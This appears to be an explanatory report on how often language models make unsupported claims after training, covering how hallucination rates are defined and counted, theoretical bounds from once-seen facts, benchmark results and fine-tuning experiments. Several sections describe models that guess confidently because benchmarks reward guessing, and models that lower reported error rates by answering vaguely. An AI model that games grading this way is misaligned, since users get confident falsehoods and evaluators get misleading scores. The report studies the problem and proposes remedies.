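# How Often Language Models Still Make Unsupported Claims After Training Against Them

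## Unsupported claims and the rates used to count them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from an enormous body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to look up dates, summarise contracts and ask about medicines, and occasionally the reply contains false information, such as a wrong birthday or a citation to an article that doesn't exist. These replies often sound as certain as correct ones. This failure is called hallucination. Developers have spent years training models to do it less, with some success, though how much depends a good deal on how hallucinations are counted.

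Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to false outputs and to answers that no evidence supports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a model hallucinates when its output conflicts with its training data or with the text it is given. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked a year later where the latest summer Olympics took place, and answer Tokyo. The right answer is Paris, but Tokyo is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes the error as a failure of factuality and not a hallucination.

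In this report, an unsupported claim is a statement that a model presents as fact but that the relevant evidence does not support. That evidence may be what is known about the world or a set of supplied documents.

Unsupported claims include false claims and claims that may be true but that the source doesn't back up. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography falsely gave November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, where Wikipedia has November 2020. Another credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to various charities. He may have made them, but the claim is unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention them.

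The relevant evidence depends on the task. A closed-book answer comes from what the model learned in training, without documents or search. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if the date was known. In three tries, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. A grounded answer is supposed to be based on documents that the model has received or found. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unsupported by the document.

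This definition excludes some misleading answers, such as replies that omit an important caveat or arrange true statements so that the reader draws a false conclusion. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found that all of them test for invented content, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on true statements that mislead. Most published rates therefore measure errors in what a model says, and a model can often improve its rate by saying less.

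### The stages of training

Models acquire these habits, and lose some of them, over several stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge of the world. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and makes the better one more likely. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers because the model writes its own. A scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. The score can reflect what people tend to prefer, or it can be a factuality reward, which rises when the claims in an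 answer are true or supported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply. All training after pre-training is called post-training, and the share of unsupported claims that remains after a given method is called the residual rate.

### Splitting an answer into claims

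A one-word answer can be marked right or wrong, but a single verdict is not very informative for a biography in which, say, three of forty statements are wrong. Min and colleagues therefore split each answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

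Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the replies into atomic facts, working from a model's first attempt. A second group of annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the question. Replies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. A system's score is the share of supported facts in each reply, averaged over all the replies in which it gave an answer. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. The score deliberately measures only whether Wikipedia supports a fact, not whether the fact is true in some absolute sense, since reliable sources sometimes contradict one another.

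Splitting text into claims takes judgment. Bang and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag, which yields three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, its background is white, and it is square. The sentence also compared sizes, but none of the three claims includes that comparison, so it goes unchecked.

Models now do much of the work of listing and checking claims. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the factual claims in each reply to a set of public test questions. Other copies of o3 took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. These checkers also make errors, which can raise or lower the reported rate.

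### Answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Answers to short factual questions don't need to be split, but they add another possible outcome, abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. SimpleQA, a test by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 questions, each with one short, settled answer. One question is about the Dutch player who scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

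The attempt rate is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. Precision is the share of those answers that are correct. In a long text, precision is the share of claims that are correct.

Tests differ in which replies they count as wrong and which as abstentions. A reply that names both Weghorst and Van Dijk is incorrect under Wei and colleagues' rules, even if it hedges. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, counts a hedged reply as not attempted if it offers several candidates and settles on none. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing supplied text in a model's parameters, uses a similar scheme and groups replies too vague to make a factual claim with refusals. So a model that learns to answer vaguely can lower its count of wrong answers without ever refusing.

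### Four rates

Call the number of correct answers *c*, the number of wrong answers *i* and the number of abstentions *a*. Most published figures are then a version of one of these:

- Wrong claims per claim made = wrong claims / all claims
- Responses with an error = responses with at least one wrong claim / all responses
- Wrong answers per question = *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- Wrong answers per question not answered correctly = *i* / (*i* + *a*)

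If every answer contains exactly one claim, the number of wrong claims per claim made is *i* / (*c* + *i*). This is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which equals one minus precision.

Papers use the term "hallucination rate" for very different fractions. *HalluScore* (2026) divides hallucinated responses by all responses. *KGHaluBench* (2026), in one of its two measures, excludes abstentions from the total. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it got partly right. Comparing these rates is not useful unless the reader checks the denominators.

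Long answers show how far apart the rates can drift. Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are wrong. This is a realistic figure for a strong model with web search: in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on three sets of long-answer questions, the lowest rates lie between 0.6% and 1.0%. Suppose also that each answer makes 30 claims, and that an error in one has no bearing on the others. Each claim has a 0.99 chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, about 0.74, which leaves

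1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

About 26% of the answers contain an error. "One claim in a hundred" and "one answer in four" describe the same model.

Real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a reply are wrong more often than early ones, probably in part because one mistake leads to the next. ChatGPT's score also fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Errors therefore cluster in some answers. If one answer in ten gets 10% of its claims wrong and the other nine get none wrong, the average is still 1% of claims, but only about 10% of answers contain an error. If 100 answers contain 30 wrong claims in total, the share of answers with an error can range from 1%, when all 30 are in one answer, to 30%, when each is in a different answer. The claim rate alone is not enough to determine where in that range a model falls.

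A model can also lower its share of wrong claims by padding its replies with safe, obvious facts. This removes no errors, so the share of responses with an error stays the same.

OpenAI has published both claim-level and response-level error rates for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, 12.7% of o3's claims are incorrect, against 4.5% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error falls from 22.0% to 4.8%. The improvement is therefore a 65% cut by the first measure and a 78% cut by the second. The older GPT-4o and o3 rank differently on the two measures, since o3 has a slightly lower rate of incorrect claims (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher rate of responses with a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). Gaps that small may be noise.

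The published 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking counts only replies with major errors. The model's replies in this sample contain about seven and a half claims each, and 4.5% of the claims are wrong. If the errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one error, six times the published rate. Part of the gap may come from errors clustering in the same replies and part from the exclusion of minor errors, but the chart does not separate the two. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, keeps both measures. The Astra card counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any error, and it tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that those rates should be far higher than the rates in ordinary use.

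For short questions, the error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. A hypothetical model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 30, has an error rate of 10% of all questions (10 out of 100), 14% of attempted answers (10 out of 70), or 25% of the questions it did not answer correctly (10 out of 40). The table compares this model with four real ones from 2024. For the real models, the first three columns come from Wei and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those.

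| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempted answer | Wrong per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 48% | 53% | 84% |

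Of the four real models, Claude 3 Haiku has the fewest wrong answers per question but by far the most per attempted answer. It abstained on most questions, and four out of five of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o answered many more questions correctly but almost never abstained, so it gave wrong answers to nearly all the rest.

Each denominator also leaves something out. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score of zero on wrong answers per question. On wrong answers per question not answered correctly, a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one gets the worst possible score, 100%, because it guessed on the only question it could not answer. This second rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, but does not measure how often that happens.

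These distinctions matter most when a developer reports that training has lowered a rate. According to the GPT-5 card, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, adds that o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Wrong answers therefore fell by almost two thirds as a share of all questions, but much less as a share of attempted answers, from 76% to 54%.

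The newer model did not answer more questions correctly. In total, the drop in errors nearly equals the rise in abstentions, although totals cannot show what happened on any single question. Many users would gladly accept abstentions in place of errors. But a lower rate after training does not by itself show what happened to the errors, because the rate can also fall when a model learns the right answers, becomes vaguer, drops its riskier claims, or makes different mistakes that the grader misses.

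## Why training leaves some errors behind

Models already make unsupported claims after pre-training, before developers try to remove them. The best-developed explanation is that, for statistical reasons, a model that imitates its training text well will produce some false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. Later training could remove these errors, but most tests of language models give points for right answers and none for "I don't know", so models score higher by guessing.

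### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) presents an early version of the argument. It concerns facts that follow from no rule, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary. A model can infer that 572 is less than 120,523 from other comparisons in its training text. But if that text never mentions that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, the model has no way to distinguish that lunch from thousands of equally plausible ones that never happened.

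The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact. The model generates text without a prompt.

The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it writes with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. In the more usual sense, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Pre-training pushes models towards matching the probabilities in real text because it rewards them for predicting text accurately.

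The next step is to estimate how often real text states a fact that the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate for problems of this sort, which is the share of observations that occur exactly once. Suppose a tiny training set mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so about 20% of future mentions should concern somebody new. (Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.)

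A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training data. It cannot distinguish true statements about these birthdays from false ones, so it spreads the 20% over both alike. Nearly all of it goes to false statements because they are far more numerous.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

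hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The third term is tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the last term shrinks as the training set grows. This version also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

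How often a calibrated model invents facts depends on the type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, the model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. References to published articles are different, because most articles appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, although they are known for doing so. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

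### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues generalised the argument in 2025 to cover questions, abstentions and errors of any type. Their main idea is that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then set up an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training text, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. It assigns a probability to every statement, and the rule is to accept a statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The inequality is

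err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it misjudges.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ is the miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements that pass the 1/|*E*| threshold and how often those same statements occur in the training distribution.

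An error that the model accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. These statements make up 10% of the test, because only half of the test is real text. When a calibrated model writes, the total probability it gives to everything it rejects, true or false, is within δ of 20%. Each rejected valid statement gets at most 1/|*E*|, so together they get at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the total goes to errors.

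A large δ would make the bound worthless, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small. If δ were not close to zero, the model could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

When the model answers questions, the middle term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005.

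For arbitrary facts the paper derives a bound that uses the once-seen share directly. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by *N*, the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If *N* is 100 million and sr is 20%, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the share of questions the model answers wrongly must be at least 18% minus δ. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. The result is often summarized as 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, but this is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

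The error rate here is the share of questions answered wrongly, with more weight given to questions that come up often. In the ten-birthday example, two of the four people appear only once, so they make up half of the people but only 20% of the mentions.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is very close to the bound. It memorises every date it has seen. For anyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the real text does, and otherwise picks one of 365 dates at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound cannot be much higher.

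Some errors come from a model's limited ability rather than from rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. The 2025 argument covers such cases too, because a model too weak to recognise the right count will also fail the Is-It-Valid test. Improving the model can remove this type of error, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

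### Tests in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen account by training models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models then generated records, and the researchers counted any that were not in the full set of true records as hallucinations.

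As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can be lower than the once-seen share because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the exact inequality, and they found that the size of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its size.

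Miao and Kearns also tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination, as the bound suggests it might. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned four older neural models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. When the once-seen share was about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%. They suggest that the repetition makes the model produce well-learned facts more often and uncertain ones less often.

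The effect of repetition depended on its timing, in opposite ways for the two model families. In the GPT-2 models, whose basic design is closer to that of present-day chatbots, late repetition raised hallucination and early repetition lowered it by 8–10%. Doing both had little or no effect in any of the four models. The intervention also had a drawback in T5-Small. Without it, the model's accuracy on direct questions kept improving slowly, although hallucination stayed high.

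These results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from fine-tuning small models on artificial data rather than from pre-training on the web. The published article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. An independent test on a large pre-trained model would be more persuasive.

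### Why guessing survives later training

Later training does not have to preserve calibration, so it could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a wild guess therefore scores better on average than abstaining, as it does for a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

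"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. A developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses. The paper supports this argument with a simple proof and the benchmark survey. It does not measure how many of the remaining errors result from this incentive, which could be the main cause or a minor one.

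The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold *t*, such as 75%, and set these scores:

- correct answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −*t*/(1 − *t*) points

Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

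Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, but its formula yields 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Setting *t* = 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

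The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher if only right answers count. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the scores per hundred questions become −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and with a penalty of 3 they become −201 and −56. A model that refused every question would score 0 and beat both. Neither model had been told of any penalty, so these scores don't show how either would behave if it had been.

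Kalai and colleagues argue that the model must be told the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model will do well under one penalty and a bold one under another, with no way to say which is better. When the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call tests that state the threshold "open rubric" evaluations and recommend converting existing benchmarks to this form. They point out that new tests devoted to hallucination rarely make it onto the leaderboards that developers care about.

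### Whether the errors are inevitable

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to models that are calibrated in the special sense above, and training after pre-training can undo that calibration. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, though the title could be misread that way.

In the birthday example, 20% of mentions concern people missing from the base model's training data. If we train the model to say "I don't know" about all of them, it makes no errors, but its output no longer resembles real text, which gives dates for those people. This makes δ about 0.20, which cancels the once-seen share and leaves a lower bound of zero. The new model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it doesn't imitate text accurately. In the everyday sense it is well calibrated, because it gives confident answers when it is right and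 says "I don't know" otherwise.

Published results for GPT-4 are loosely consistent with this explanation. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. Choosing among four options differs from writing freely, though, so these results are weak evidence about the calibration the theorem requires.

Kalai and colleagues show how to avoid hallucination even more simply, with a program that has a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless as a general assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the same problem using the theory of what computers can and cannot compute. Abstaining on every input trivially prevents hallucination, so the paper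 examines the conflict between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers over a large range of questions.

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how much it has learned. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, a guess is right only one time in 365, so abstaining loses almost nothing. But if a model is accurately 40% confident in each of 100 answers, and the threshold for answering is 75%, it should decline them all. That avoids about 60 wrong answers and gives up about 40 right ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

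Several papers nonetheless claim, or come close to claiming, that hallucination is unavoidable, but they rest on different assumptions. Kalai and colleagues dispute some of these papers, including *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. They accept that no computer program can reliably solve problems that are computationally too hard, such as breaking strong encryption, but their framework counts "I don't know" as a valid answer to those problems. Proofs of this type no longer show that hallucination is unavoidable if the system can decline to answer.

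In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat a model as a limited memory that has to distinguish a small set of random facts from a vast number of plausible non-facts. They prove that in this idealised setting, even with perfect data and perfect training, the most memory-efficient strategy is to give some non-facts high confidence rather than to forget facts or abstain. A Bloom filter, a compact tool for checking whether an item belongs to a set, similarly saves space by occasionally accepting an item that does not belong. On this account, a model may be unable to abstain in the right places because it cannot tell that its confidence is misplaced. The theorem covers only patternless facts held inside the model. A developer could also accept less efficient storage, or let the model look facts up.

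*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, concerns the range of things a model can write. Kalai and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or suffer mode collapse, in which it produces only part of the range of valid responses. An assistant for factual questions can tolerate some mode collapse because it needs only one good answer, but a model that kept to a narrow set of safe statements would write poorly and might leave out what a user needed.

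The bounds also guarantee fewer errors than their headline versions suggest. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim about how often. One version of Kalai and Vempala's result drops an assumption about how the probability of unseen facts is distributed, but its correction term grows with the training set. If the set is large enough, that version no longer guarantees any errors. *Innovation* aims to strengthen the existence result and find new lower bounds on the rate.

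Remaining errors therefore do not prove that a model has reached a mathematical limit. But the theorems give a reason to expect a tradeoff in removing the last errors, most likely the loss of some answers that the model would have got right.

### Errors about facts the model knows

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models answer incorrectly even when they know the relevant facts, using a set of questions called TrapQA. The larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them, so the model has to choose the other. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, to see whether the model knew them, and turned off web search throughout.

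In one condition, the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, and the model had to recall the rest. In another, the prompt also included both scientists' profiles. Error rates in the table are shares of all questions unless stated otherwise. "Both facts known" means that the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Error rate when both facts known (names only) | Share of errors with both facts known |
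|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
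| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% occurred when it had answered both incorrectly. Knowledge still helped. At low reasoning, Claude's error rate was 19% when it knew both facts and 40% when it did not. When given the profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

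More reasoning helped some models much more than others. It cut Claude's errors on questions where it knew both facts from about 424 to 66, and its other errors from about 275 to 116. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, and Gemini did marginally worse. Gemini also helped write the questions, so comparisons between it and the other models are unreliable.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competing associations. A model may have seen one link so often in training, such as that between Einstein and special relativity, that the link overrides a detail in the question, such as the word "not". Their theory predicts this when the misleading link is much more frequent in the training text than the correct one. Nobody outside the companies can check those frequencies, and the closest available test does not support the simplest version of the idea, which is that models favour famous names. If that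 were so, models would make more errors when the wrong scientist was the better known of the two, but they made fewer in every configuration. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading links must be more specific, for example between a person and a particular prize or institution.

The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday decisions, each containing all the information needed to answer it. The design draws on examples such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek Chat.

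These rates show that teaching a model more facts would leave some errors in place. The once-seen argument is no reason to think such errors are permanent, and supplying the profiles removed nearly all of them. The rates are not estimates of how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the questions to mislead and allowed only two answers.

### Intervening before post-training

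Some researchers have tried to correct the base model itself. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) observe that a model may assign some probability to the right answer but rank it far below a popular wrong one. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its 50 most likely candidates. They attribute this to uneven training text. If a corpus mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times as often as another brand's blue ones, the model may learn that shoes are red and give the brand little weight.

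The method first collects the wrong answers that a model most often gives to each category of question. It then pairs each question's correct answer with five of these common errors. The model is trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, while ordinary next-word training continues on the correct answers. Despite its name, the method starts from finished base models such as Qwen3 and does not change the original pre-training run.

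On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 13% to 38% for the version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It rose from 16% to 49% for the 8-billion version and from 19% to 63% for the 14-billion version. The gains were smaller on EntityQuestions, a much larger set, where accuracy rose from 16% to 28% for the 4-billion version and from 21% to 31% for the 8-billion version. Even the 14-billion version failed to answer more than a third of the PopQA questions correctly.

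Preference optimisation and next-word training both seem to matter. For the smallest model on PopQA, preference optimisation alone lowered accuracy to 10%, next-word training alone raised it to 30%, and the two combined raised it to 38%.

The training questions come from the same datasets as the test questions, and the main text of the paper describes no separate set held back for testing, so much of the improvement may be memorisation of the answers taught. That would still be useful for anyone who wants a model to learn a fixed list of facts, but it would not show that the model has become more reliable about other obscure subjects. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

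Liu and colleagues argue that base models are easier to correct than post-trained models, but their own comparison shows only a small advantage. On PopQA, the method added 25 percentage points to the base version of the smallest model and 23 to the post-trained version.

They also report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but results for the smallest model were mixed. Its score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on GSM8K, a school-mathematics test, but rose from 14.5 to 17.2 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage in the same comparison, reducing the GSM8K score to 0.5. This may be partly because the model no longer wrote out its solutions, but it shows how much adding facts by fine-tuning alone can harm a model's other abilities.

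## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for factual accuracy

Fine-tuning a model on accurate answers can make it less accurate, because answers containing facts the model never learned may teach it to guess. Preference optimisation avoids part of this problem by training on comparisons between answers that the model could have written itself. In published experiments, it has cut the share of unsupported claims by anything from under 3% to about 65%. But some of the trained models make more unsupported claims in total than before, because their answers are longer.

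### Training on unfamiliar facts

When asked where Benedict is located, Google's PaLM 2-S base model gave answers such as Louisiana and New Mexico instead of the expected answer, Hubbard County. Fine-tuning on that answer adds a fact, but it also trains the model to name a place when it has no basis for choosing one. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach models to make things up.

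Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on short questions about 12 kinds of fact. They first checked which questions PaLM 2-S could already answer. They gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts in their data.

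They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually after 5–10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and the unknown ones had clearly reduced its test accuracy.

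A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Suppose half of the training examples are known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half, the score falls to 36.4%.

In the most extreme run, the model was fine-tuned only on facts it didn't already know. With early stopping, it still correctly answered 96% of test questions about facts it had known firmly before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes through the training data it correctly answered only 56%. The test counts correct answers, so it measures false ones only indirectly, but the drop shows that fine-tuning can stop a model from using knowledge it already has.

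A model fine-tuned only on facts it always got right scored 40.5%, lower than the 43.6% scored by one fine-tuned on facts it got right some of the time. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to help it retrieve facts of that kind.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of the same problem by Kang, Wallace and colleagues. They found that when answering an unfamiliar question, a fine-tuned model imitates the answers given to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were confident and specific, the model's answer will be too. Kang and colleagues therefore proposed teaching models to abstain, or to give less detail, on unfamiliar questions. The 2025 paper also describes later work by Sun and colleagues, who found that a newly learned answer becomes more likely even in unrelated contexts. This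 suggests that new facts can also cause errors when a model inserts a recently learned name where it does not belong.

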